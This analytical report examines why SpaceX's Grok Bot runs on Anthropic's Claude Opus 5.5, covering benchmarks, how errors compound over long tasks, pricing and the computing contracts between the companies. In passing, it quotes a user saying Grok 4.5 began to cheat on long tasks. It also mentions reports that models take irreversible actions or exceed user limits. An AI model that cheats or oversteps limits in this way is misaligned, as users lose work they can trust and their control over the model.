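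Musk's most direct statement came on 10 November, five weeks after the announcement. He called Opus 5.5 "a masterpiece" and said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceXAI had not yet released, was "not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This is strong evidence for the view that SpaceX conceded Claude is the better model, because if even the next Grok model was worse than Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 very likely was too.

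Company heads rarely praise a rival's product over their own, especially at a publicly traded company, so these statements deserve a good deal of weight. But Musk also had other reasons to be generous. His July post was part of a discussion about Anthropic's use of SpaceX's data centres, and in it he also promised not to cut Anthropic off in a way that would badly hurt it. Anthropic is a large customer of those data centres, which gave him a reason to be polite. In November he combined the praise with a prediction that Grok 5 would soon overtake Opus 5.5, and modest expectations for Grok 4.8 would make that improvement look more impressive.

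### How Opus 5.5 compares with the Grok models of early October

Test results don't depend on Musk's motives. The best-known general comparison is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently and combines their results into one score. The company revises the index often, and scores from different versions can't be compared.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 61, Fable 5 a score of 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. Less than three weeks later, the company listed all three models two points higher. They are unlikely to have improved by the same amount, so the scoring had probably changed. The scores became even harder to compare in September, when Opus 5.5 went to the top of version 4.3 with only 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, although Grok 4.6 had scored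 61 in August. A reader who compared those two scores would wrongly conclude that Grok 4.6 was better than Opus 5.5.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, it published detailed scores for Opus 5.5 but named no Grok model. The rankings still set an upper limit on Grok's score, because if the company lists the top six models without Grok, any Grok model it tested scored no higher than the sixth. The September limit comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reported that Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, had taken second place.

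| Test | What it involves | Opus 5.5 | Most a tested Grok can have scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3 (late September) | Ten tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge | 58 | 56 |
| Intelligence Index 5 (27 October) | Nine tests, most of them new or revised | 58 | 50 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, marked on whether a maintainer would accept the change | 46% | 42% |
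| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research tasks on a command line, each needing to pass every check | 59% | 58% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 68% | 60% |

Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 on the day it came out, so it had probably tested Grok 4.7 by 27 October, five weeks after that model's release. If so, Opus 5.5 was at least eight points ahead of every Grok model on version 5. The gap could be much larger, because the last column gives only limits.

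However, the index is only a rough guide to how well a model would do Grok Bot's work. In version 5, office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. Research-level physics problems count for 10%, twice as much as AutomationBench, which tests carrying out jobs across business software and would matter more to an accounts department. Opus 5.5 also led none of the three office-work tests. Sonnet 5.5 led the test of long office projects, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench, and Muse Wonder Full led the test on professional documents. Grok led none of them either, so these results cast more doubt on Musk's phrase "best back end model" than on the view that Claude is better than Grok.

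SpaceXAI's own figures in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) include Claude Fable 5.1 but not Opus 5.5, which came out a day later. Fable 5.1 is a reasonable stand-in, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the two models at the same level "on most work". Opus 5.5 may be slightly stronger, because it scored higher on HLE-Diamond and on both versions of the index.

| Test | What it involves | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
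|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a command line that last several hours | 20.3% | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Office projects that last several hours (rating) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,678 |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 56.4% |
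| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 48.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% |

Fable 5.1 beats Grok 4.7 on four of the seven tests and loses on three. SpaceXAI chose the tests, and a company announcing a model has reason to include ones the model does well on, so its figures are most convincing where Grok loses. Grok's largest loss is on Terminal-Bench, where Fable completed about 50% more jobs than Grok 4.7.

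AA-Briefcase is the test closest to what Grok Bot does, and the two models are almost level on it. It uses Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Under the standard formula, a 21-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1,812 in October, 155 points above Grok 4.7, which would mean winning about 71% of comparisons, although the ratings were taken a month apart and may have drifted.

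Claude's advantage in Grok Bot could be smaller than these scores suggest, partly because of the harness. Artificial Analysis runs several of its agent tests in its own harness, Stirrup, but SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 for Grok Bot's harness, so Grok may do better in the app than in the tests.

The other is effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, though low effort cost about a tenth as much. SpaceX hasn't disclosed which setting Grok Bot uses. A service that handles errands for hundreds of thousands of users is unlikely to run all of them at maximum effort, and Opus 5.5 at low effort might well score below a Grok model at high effort.

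Benchmarks also leave out qualities that matter in an agent with access to someone's inbox. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits a user has set. It also resists prompt injection (hidden instructions in emails and web pages) better than Opus 5 does. These could be good reasons to choose it for Grok Bot, but Anthropic did not compare it with Grok in that announcement, and Musk did not mention safety as a reason.

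### The evidence from August that Grok had caught up

Two months before the announcement, Grok looked much closer to Claude. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on 12 August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Claude Fable 5 and two behind Claude Opus 5. Hall reported the result the same day, along with SpaceXAI's claim that it had matched the leading models.

Grok 4.6 did best on agent tasks, which are what Grok Bot is for. It scored in the top two on τ³-Banking, in which a model acts as a bank's customer service agent, talking with a customer and using the bank's software. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 88.4%, about the same as the leaders. It also tied with Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, at 59, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

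Coding results were just as close. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reported CursorBench 3.2 scores of 70.8% for Grok 4.6, 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, makes that test, and Musk promoted the result by quoting a fan account. The scores are fair evidence that Grok was about as good as the other two models, though a lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that it was better.

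If Grok 4.6 had nearly caught up in August, Anthropic's later release of a better model, Opus 5.5, partly explains a concession in October. Grok 4.7 did not improve enough to keep up with Opus 5.5.

The August tests may also have been too easy to show which of the leading models would cope better with harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%, level with the best. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored only 20.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tied with it on the August index, scored 37.3%. Sol was the same model throughout, so a newer rival can't explain this gap.

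Grok didn't always fall behind on harder tests. In SpaceXAI's figures, Grok 4.6 still beat Sol on AA-Briefcase, and the two were nearly level on CursorBench 4.0. Grok seems to have been weak at particular kinds of long job rather than at difficult work in general.

### How a small gap grows over a long task

A model can be only slightly less reliable than another at each step and still be much less reliable at a whole job. Suppose Expense Manager needs 50 steps to produce the weekly summary, and one uncorrected mistake at any step makes the summary wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent (a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another), its chance of getting the whole job right is p⁵⁰.

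If a summary takes 50 steps and all of them must succeed, a model with a 98% success rate per step produces a correct summary 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), while a model with a 99% rate does so 61% of the time.

| Success at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A user would hardly notice a difference between the two models from a single question, but if both summarized expenses every week, the better model would get the summary right far more often.

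The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate success rates per step from benchmark results. Fable 5.1 completed 57.9% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 jobs and Grok 4.7 completed 38.0%. If each job took 100 steps, their success rates per step would be about 99.5% and 99.0%, so a difference of half a percentage point per step would be enough to produce a 20-point gap in completed jobs.

The number of turns a model takes matters as much as its success rate per turn, and Grok had an advantage here. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task on average, while Opus 5 took about 103. If Grok succeeded at 98% of its turns and Opus at 99%, Grok would complete 34% of the tasks and Opus 36%. A model that needs half as many turns can make about twice as many mistakes per turn and still complete almost as many tasks.

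Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly, because mistakes tend to cluster. A model that misreads a rule in the expenses policy will misjudge every receipt the rule covers, so its mistakes are concentrated in a few bad summaries and more of the others are correct. In the extreme case, where all 50 steps succeed or fail together, the two models would complete 98% and 99% of the jobs, and the large gap between them would shrink to one percentage point.

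Models also catch some of their mistakes. If the 98% model noticed and fixed half of its errors, it would do as well as a 99% model that fixed none. SpaceXAI says it made Grok 4.7 better at checking its own work, which may be one reason the model improved so much on Terminal-Bench.

Other models get worse as a task goes on. In *a quiet day* (2026), AINews, a newsletter that collects posts by AI developers, quoted a user who said Grok 4.5 "seems to get tired" and began to cheat after using about half of its context window. This is one person's impression of a model that SpaceXAI has since replaced twice. If the user is right, the model would do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts from its early steps.

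Users can limit the damage from Grok Bot's mistakes by checking its work. In the expenses example, the Bot only drafts messages, so the worker can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it. A gap in reliability matters most for routines that run unattended.

### What SpaceX may have conceded

People who call the announcement a concession may mean that Claude is better than Grok at some tasks, that it is better at most tasks, or that SpaceXAI has given up competing. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

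Claude is almost certainly better at some tasks. Musk would hardly have named it otherwise, and SpaceXAI's own figures show a Claude model well ahead on long command-line jobs. But that concedes little, because Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 at legal work and electrical engineering, and a company can use a rival's model for some jobs while being proud of its own. In July, AINews quoted a developer who thought Grok 4.5 was a little worse than the best models but said it "doesn't need to be" as good if an agent uses it as one of several models.

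Whether Claude is better at most tasks depends on how one counts them. It is probably better at most *difficult* tasks, given its lead on the October index and Musk's comments in November. Lauren, the Grok Bot employee, said that every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, which also suggests that SpaceX preferred it for general use.

But many of the tasks people give an agent are easy, and several models can do them equally well. Another developer in the same newsletter doubted he could tell Sol, Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 apart in a blind test for 95% of his daily uses. He did not list Grok, but the same is probably true of it. If so, Claude could win most benchmarks and still answer most messages to Grok Bot no better than Grok would.

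The claim that SpaceXAI has given up competing is weak. The company released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model, and Grok 4.8 is larger still. Musk's figure for Grok 4.8, reported by IT之家, is 2.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), compared with 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5. Training models of this size is very expensive, and a company that planned to rely on Anthropic would have little reason to do it.

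Those releases all came before the October announcement, so SpaceX could have changed its plans afterwards. Musk's comments in November make that unlikely. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which means between 10 January and 10 February 2027. In early December the prediction was still unresolved.

Musk's forecasts are better evidence of SpaceXAI's goals than of when it will reach them. In July he expected to overtake his competitors' largest models soon. In September he thought Grok 4.9 might match Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. He had also said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week, but eight weeks later SpaceXAI still hadn't released it.

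Grok 5 could also meet the November target of passing Opus 5.5 and still be behind Anthropic's best model. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Anthropic is likely to have newer models by February. Musk seemed to assume this in July, when he wrote that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon".

A fair test would compare Grok 5 with Opus 5.5 on the same version of an index and at stated effort settings. To beat Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Grok 5 would need more than 58 points, at least eight more than any Grok model that Artificial Analysis had tested by late October. That improvement would be large but not implausible, since Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5 on an earlier version of the index after about a month. If Grok 5 wins, Musk's promise to use the best model for each task would require Grok Bot to replace Claude with Grok 5, at least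 for the tasks where Grok 5 is better.

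## The view that SpaceX is moving into selling access to many companies' models

Another explanation for the October announcement is that SpaceX is becoming an aggregator, a business that sells access to many companies' models through one product. An aggregator can do well without owning the best model if it has customers and other companies will supply it with models.

Daily Beirut suggested something like this soon after the announcement, when it described Grok Bot as a router for other companies' models. On 15 October, Smith (2026) wrote in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* that SpaceX "wants to be the single line item" for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account. Together, these points suggest the argument that SpaceX makes its money from the customer relationship, the agent software and the subscription, and can replace the models behind them whenever a better or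 cheaper one comes out.

### Why the app could be worth more than the model

An office worker who has used Expense Manager for six months would have to set up a lot again to move to a rival's agent. The cloud computer holds the worker's files and sign-ins, and the Bot has saved skills, weekly routines and a memory of how the firm handles odd claims. If SpaceX replaces Claude with another model, the worker keeps all of this and may not notice the change.

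SpaceXAI seems to have wanted this kind of attachment. According to its *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), a central design question was how the interface should shape the relationship between user and agent, and the designers wanted an agent that could hold responsibilities beyond a single session. Loyal users make it safer to change models, but a company that used only its own models would want them too, so this is weak evidence of an aggregator strategy.

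The models themselves are harder to build a business on because the lead changes so often. Grok had nearly caught up in August, but Opus 5.5 pulled ahead in September. A company that sells only its own model loses ground whenever a rival improves, which an aggregator can avoid by buying access to the rival's model.

Cursor had already shown that selling access to many companies' models could work. Investors were discussing a $50 billion valuation for it in April, when many of the models its customers used came from other companies. Midjourney and Suno would extend the approach to images and music.

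### What subscribers pay for

On 12 October, five days after Musk's post, SpaceXAI introduced The X Subscription, which combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X's paid features. The prices below come from its *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). One unit of usage is the amount included in the Plus plan.

| Plan | Price per month | Included usage | Price per unit | Includes Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
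| Plus | $8 | 1 unit | $8.00 | No |
| Premium | $30 | 4 units | $7.50 | Yes |
| Super | $100 | 15 units | $6.67 | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 units | $4.00 | Yes |

When Grok Bot launched in August, Constellation Research gave its starting price as $120 a month. Ten days later, SpaceXAI added it to several cheaper plans, according to the company's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), and new customers can now get it for $30. SpaceX seems to care more about gaining customers at this stage than about what it earns from each one.

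On the new plans, Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps share one weekly pool of usage. When the pool runs out, the subscriber can spend prepaid credit or wait for the next week, as Cursor's *Plans and billing* explains. An older copy of *Plans and billing* describes the previous system, in which Grok Bot had its own weekly allowance and Cursor billed any extra use afterwards. Customers who have kept their old Cursor plans still pay this way.

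The more important change is who pays when a Bot uses an expensive model. Customers bore the extra cost under the September billing rule, but SpaceX bears it, at least initially, under the single price per token in SpaceXSI's November FAQ. SpaceX could recover the money by making the pools smaller or charging more for all usage, and then every subscriber would pay a little towards the tasks that go to Claude.

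The rule fixes the price of a token, but models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task. If Claude takes more turns than Grok to finish a job, as Opus 5 did in the office-work test described earlier, the job will use more of the pool.

In Cursor, the coding tool, the same subscription's shared pool covers only Grok models, and SpaceXAI bills other companies' models separately at their API list prices. A programmer who selects Opus 5.5 in Cursor therefore pays for Claude on top of the subscription, while a Bot can use the same model at the pool's ordinary rate.

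Cursor's rule may apply to code that a Bot requests, because Cloud Agents write it in the user's own Cursor account. A subscriber whose default model is Claude could presumably be charged separately for work that began as a message to Grok Bot, though Cursor's billing page doesn't address this.

SpaceX also earns money differently in the two products. If it charges programmers Anthropic's list price for Claude, it must buy Claude at a discount to profit from the resale. In Grok Bot, its profit is what remains of the subscription fee after it pays for the work. The aggregator argument depends mostly on this subscription profit, and therefore on how much each task costs SpaceX.

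### What a task costs on each model

Suppose Expense Manager's weekly summary uses 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The input is much larger because the model rereads the record of its work at every step.

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking cloud spending. SpaceXAI charges $2 and $6 for Grok 4.7, its newest released model at the time of the announcement. At these prices, one summary costs:

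Grok 4.7: 0.2 × $2 + 0.01 × $6 = $0.46

Opus 5.5: 0.2 × $4 + 0.01 × $20 = $1.00

If a share *s* of such tasks goes to Claude and the rest to Grok, the average cost in dollars is 0.46 + 0.54*s*.

| Share of tasks sent to Claude | Average cost per task | Increase over Grok alone | Tasks that $30 would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.46 | – | 65 |
| 10% | $0.51 | 12% | 58 |
| 50% | $0.73 | 59% | 41 |
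| 100% | $1.00 | 117% | 30 |

A company could send only its hardest tasks to Claude, perhaps one in ten, and advertise that it uses the best models while paying little more than it would for Grok alone. Grok Bot employee Lauren's October statement implies that Grok Bot sends everything to Claude, which would more than double the cost.

The last column uses the Premium plan's monthly price. SpaceX has less than $30 to spend on a subscriber's Bots, because the same payment covers Grok, Cursor and X. But many subscribers probably use less than they pay for, which is how flat-rate services usually make their profit. Ultra subscribers are the riskiest customers because they pay $4 per unit of usage, compared with $7.50 on Premium. An Ultra subscriber who uses the whole pool therefore leaves SpaceX much less money per task to pay for Claude.

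SpaceX's real costs are unknown. It may have negotiated a discount on Claude, and it runs Grok on its own computers, so it pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price. If it pays full price for Claude and runs Grok for half the list price, sending the summary to Claude costs it an extra 77 cents, rather than the 54 cents at list prices. If it also gets a 30% discount on Claude, the difference falls to 47 cents. SpaceX also gives up the rent it could earn on the computers that run Grok.

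The cost difference is smaller on long jobs, where most of the input is text the model has recently processed. Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens for such text, according to CloudZero. Forkast, a technology news site, gave the equivalent price for Grok 4.5 as $0.50. If Grok 4.7 costs the same as Grok 4.5 and 90% of the input qualifies, the summary costs about 19 cents on Grok and 32 cents on Claude, a difference of 13 cents, before any charge for storing the text.

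The example also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. According to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 writes far more tokens per task than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubles the cost per task at its highest effort setting. Claude may also need more tokens than the example allows. A reliable comparison would need SpaceX's own usage records.

Under the November rule, SpaceX will usually save money when its router picks Grok. Customers can't see which model answered, so they could not easily tell whether SpaceX used Claude less often than Musk's "best outcome" promise requires. There is no evidence that it does this. The September arrangement gave SpaceX less reason to underuse Claude, because customers paid for the expensive model and could check whether they had received it.

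### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic sells Claude directly to many of the office workers and programmers SpaceX wants as customers. It could raise its prices, keep its best features for its own products or stop supplying SpaceX, as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor. Anthropic's terms may limit what SpaceX can resell. If Anthropic raised the price of Opus 5.5 by half, the average task in the 50% row of the table would cost 98 cents instead of 73, and SpaceX would have to absorb the increase or change what subscribers pay.

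SpaceX owns a competent model, Grok, and can threaten to send more work to it, which limits how much Anthropic can charge. Claude's price has also fallen. Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less than Opus 5, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But the threat to switch is weakest for long, difficult jobs, because Grok is a poor substitute there and SpaceX has the best reason to buy Claude for them.

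### SpaceX's spending on its own models

SpaceX's heavy spending on making its own models would seem odd if models were simply replaceable supplies. The Information, a technology news outlet, wrote in July that the company "isn't just renting out its cloud capacity" and was still trying to build a regular AI business.

A defender of the aggregator view can answer that an aggregator benefits from having its own cheap model. Supermarkets sell their own brands beside other companies' goods and often make more on their own brands. In the example above, every summary that stays on Grok saves 54 cents at list prices. Cursor also trained its own models while selling access to other companies' models.

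This answers the objection about spending well, but the terms of The X Subscription are harder to explain. SpaceXAI includes Grok in the shared pool and charges programmers extra for everyone else's models. It also promotes the plans as offering at least twice as much coding usage "with our models" as comparable Cursor plans. These prices push programmers towards Grok and suit a company that mainly wants to sell its own model, while keeping rivals' models available for customers who insist on them.

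The aggregator view therefore fits Grok Bot better than it fits the subscription as a whole. Within Grok Bot, SpaceX seems to treat models as interchangeable, since it charges one rate and doesn't promise a fixed set of suppliers.

### Buying in as a stopgap

SpaceX may also be buying Claude only until Grok catches up, which Musk expects to happen with Grok 5. The best counterargument is that a better language model would not replace Suno or Midjourney. SpaceX would need a music model to replace Suno, and Musk named Midjourney even though SpaceX already had an image model. But pictures and songs are a small part of what people ask an office agent to do. SpaceX could keep buying access to Suno and Midjourney for years while using only Grok for everything else, and few people would then call it an aggregator.

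The flexible wording of the documents does not help decide the question either. Because they do not commit SpaceX to a fixed set of suppliers, it can add more, but it can also drop Anthropic without breaking a commitment to customers. The stopgap explanation is therefore hard to rule out.

### Where the money comes from now

Subscriptions were a small part of SpaceXAI's business in mid-2026. Forkast reported in its coverage of Grok 4.5 that more than 95% of the company's revenue came from renting out computing power, including $920 million a month from Google and about $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers, 1.6% of its users. At $30 a month each, they would have brought in $57 million a month, less than 3% of the monthly revenue from those two rental contracts.

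These figures predate the Cursor purchase, which brought in many paying customers. They also describe the business in the past, and the aggregator argument is about where it is going. In its stock market filing, SpaceX estimated the market for business applications at $22.7 trillion, compared with $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure and $760 billion for consumer subscriptions. These estimates deserve little trust, since companies selling shares tend to describe enormous markets, but they do show that SpaceX was telling investors to expect most of its growth from software that businesses use.

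Grok Bot still has to win those customers. By the time Constantin wrote about Musk's announcement, Meta's competing agent, Muse, had reportedly passed 3 million weekly users, about seven times Grok Bot's September figure. People who don't yet depend on Grok Bot can leave easily, so the argument about customer relationships applies only weakly to them.

### How Microsoft and Cursor combine models

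Microsoft trains its own models and sells access to other companies' models, including through GitHub, which it owns. The Signal, a newsletter, reported that GitHub added Grok 4.6 to its coding assistant, Copilot, two days after the model's release. That same day, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, one of Copilot's main competitors, so it was supplying a model to a rival of the product it had just bought.

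Such arrangements are common in this industry, so SpaceX's use of Claude looks less like a dramatic change of direction. They also show that a large company can offer rivals' models without giving up its own. But Microsoft is selling access to a range of models in a fairly literal sense, because Copilot names the model that answered. Grok Bot's customers, by contrast, buy finished work and can't choose which model produces it.

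Cursor before the purchase is the closest precedent for an aggregator, since it combined outside models with its own and depended heavily on suppliers. Yet even Cursor wanted better models of its own and welcomed SpaceX's computing power as a way to build them.

### Signs of a lasting change

The clearest test will come if a new Grok model beats Claude at Grok Bot's work. A company that was only filling a gap would then stop buying outside language models or keep them as backups, whereas an aggregator would go on buying them for the tasks they did better or more cheaply and look for new suppliers.

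Customers can't see which model handles each request, so the published list of sub-processors is the best evidence of SpaceX's plans. If Anthropic were removed, that would suggest that using Claude was a stopgap, while the addition of several new model companies would suggest a lasting business in selling access to their models. However, the list shows only who may receive data, and a company could stay on it while handling almost no requests.

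Changes in pricing would be more informative, because they would cost SpaceX money. If the company let programmers use the shared pool for Claude in Cursor, it would give up its main way of steering them towards Grok, and the aggregator view would become much more convincing. If it began charging extra for Claude in Grok Bot, that would suggest it found the current arrangement too expensive to keep.

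SpaceX's financial reports may eventually provide evidence too. A commitment to buy outside models for several years would be strong evidence of a lasting change, especially if subscription income were also growing quickly. Further spending on Grok would not settle the question, because an aggregator with a cheap model of its own would also spend money on that model.

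## The view that the choice follows from existing ties between SpaceX and Anthropic

By the time Musk named Claude, SpaceX and Anthropic were already important customers of each other. Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centres, and SpaceX bought Claude through Cursor. A third explanation for the October announcement is that SpaceX used the supplier it already had and Anthropic had too much at stake to refuse.

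IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) called the relationship an alliance and attributed it to computing power, access to customers and the two companies' competitive interests. IDC was writing about Cursor and did so a month before Musk's post, so applying its argument to Grok Bot is an inference.

### The Colossus contract

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre near Memphis. The deal gave it more than 300 megawatts of capacity within a month, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models). Anthropic badly needed the GPUs. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold.

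Anthropic raised several usage limits the same day, including the API limits for its Opus models. Cursor buys Claude through an API, so SpaceX's computers may have helped Anthropic sell Opus to SpaceX. When Expense Manager sends a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic might process it on Colossus 1. But Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, and it has not said where it handles Grok Bot's requests.

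SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its headline. The 35 months at full price come to $43.75 billion, and the two cheaper months make up the rest.

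The filing describes capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", while Anthropic's announcement mentions only Colossus 1. Bloomberg called the deal "expanded", so the companies had probably added to it after the announcement. Some reports, including Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), give $1.25 billion a month as the price of Colossus 1 alone, which probably overstates it.

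The $45 billion total is also not guaranteed. Because of the 90-day exit, each company is committed at any time to only about three more months, or $3.75 billion.

### What each company could lose

Anthropic and Google together pay SpaceX about $2.17 billion a month for computing, and Anthropic's share is 58%. SpaceX needs the income because its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would exceed that loss, although SpaceX has to pay for electricity and maintenance out of the fee.

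SpaceX could also spare the machines. Gergely estimated that Colossus 1 made up about 45% of SpaceX's AI computing capacity in May, and wondered whether some of it had been idle. Musk explained that SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Colossus 2 is more likely to cause friction, because SpaceX trains Grok 5 there and also rents part of it to Anthropic, its largest known tenant. If Grok 5 needed more chips, SpaceX would have to choose between using them for Grok 5 and renting them to Anthropic.

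Anthropic pays a fee of $15 billion a year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that the company was on course in May for $47 billion in annual revenue, so the fee would take about a third of it. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic would save the fee but would have to find other computers quickly. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service.

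That estimate equals 2.4 to 4 months of rent. If SpaceX needed that long to find a new tenant after Anthropic left, a break would cost the two companies roughly the same. SpaceX might well find one sooner, since it could start looking during the 90 days' notice and computing power was scarce. SpaceX therefore probably had the stronger position in the computing contract in 2026.

Its advantage should shrink as Anthropic's other suppliers deliver. Anthropic listed them in its May announcement:

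| Supplier | Size of deal | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts | Within a month |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity | None |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion investment | None |

Amazon's first gigawatt alone is about three times the size of Colossus 1. Anthropic therefore relied on SpaceX most heavily in the months when SpaceX bought Cursor and launched Grok Bot, and Anthropic may hardly need Colossus by late 2027.

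Claude also gives Anthropic some bargaining power over SpaceX. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) describes Claude as the most heavily used family of models in Cursor and estimates that Anthropic has several billion dollars a year of coding business at stake. If Cursor paid Anthropic $3 billion a year, that would be $250 million a month, a fifth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. But SpaceX would find Claude harder to replace than that sum suggests, because programmers who prefer Claude could leave Cursor for Anthropic's own coding tool.

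Each company can therefore answer a threat over one contract with a threat over the other. Anthropic could withdraw Claude from Cursor and Grok Bot if SpaceX gave notice on Colossus, and SpaceX could give notice if Anthropic withdrew Claude first. How quickly Anthropic could withdraw Claude depends on the notice period in its agreement with Cursor, which neither company has published.

### Musk's promise

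According to Begeek, Musk supported his July promise not to cut Anthropic off in a harmful way with examples from his other businesses. Tesla said in 2014 that it would not sue people who used its patents in good faith, and it later opened its charging network to other carmakers. SpaceX also launches satellites for competitors of its own satellite service, and Musk said it doesn't overcharge them. The launch business is the closest parallel, since those customers also depend on a competitor for something they can't easily get elsewhere.

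Begeek was only partly persuaded, citing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that he can be aggressive towards rivals. It thought Anthropic's payments were better protection than his word. It also worried that hosting a competitor's computing gives SpaceX an unusually close view of that competitor, though it assumed Anthropic had negotiated safeguards.

The promise is also fairly narrow, because SpaceX could give the full 90 days' notice, let Anthropic move out in an orderly way and argue that it had done no serious harm. Musk had sounded more conditional in May, when he wrote that nobody he met at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector" and that Claude would probably be good so long as "they engage in critical self-examination", a condition that Musk would presumably judge himself.

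### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

The dispute between OpenAI and Cursor involved a supplier that had no computing contract with SpaceX. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI used the clause on 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase. It proposed to end the agreement on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

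OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* bases the decision on the past conduct of Musk's companies. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. SpaceX now owned Twitter and xAI as well as Cursor. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of misuse.

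The post also mentions Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI felt a greater duty to control who used its models as they became more capable. According to State of AI, OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

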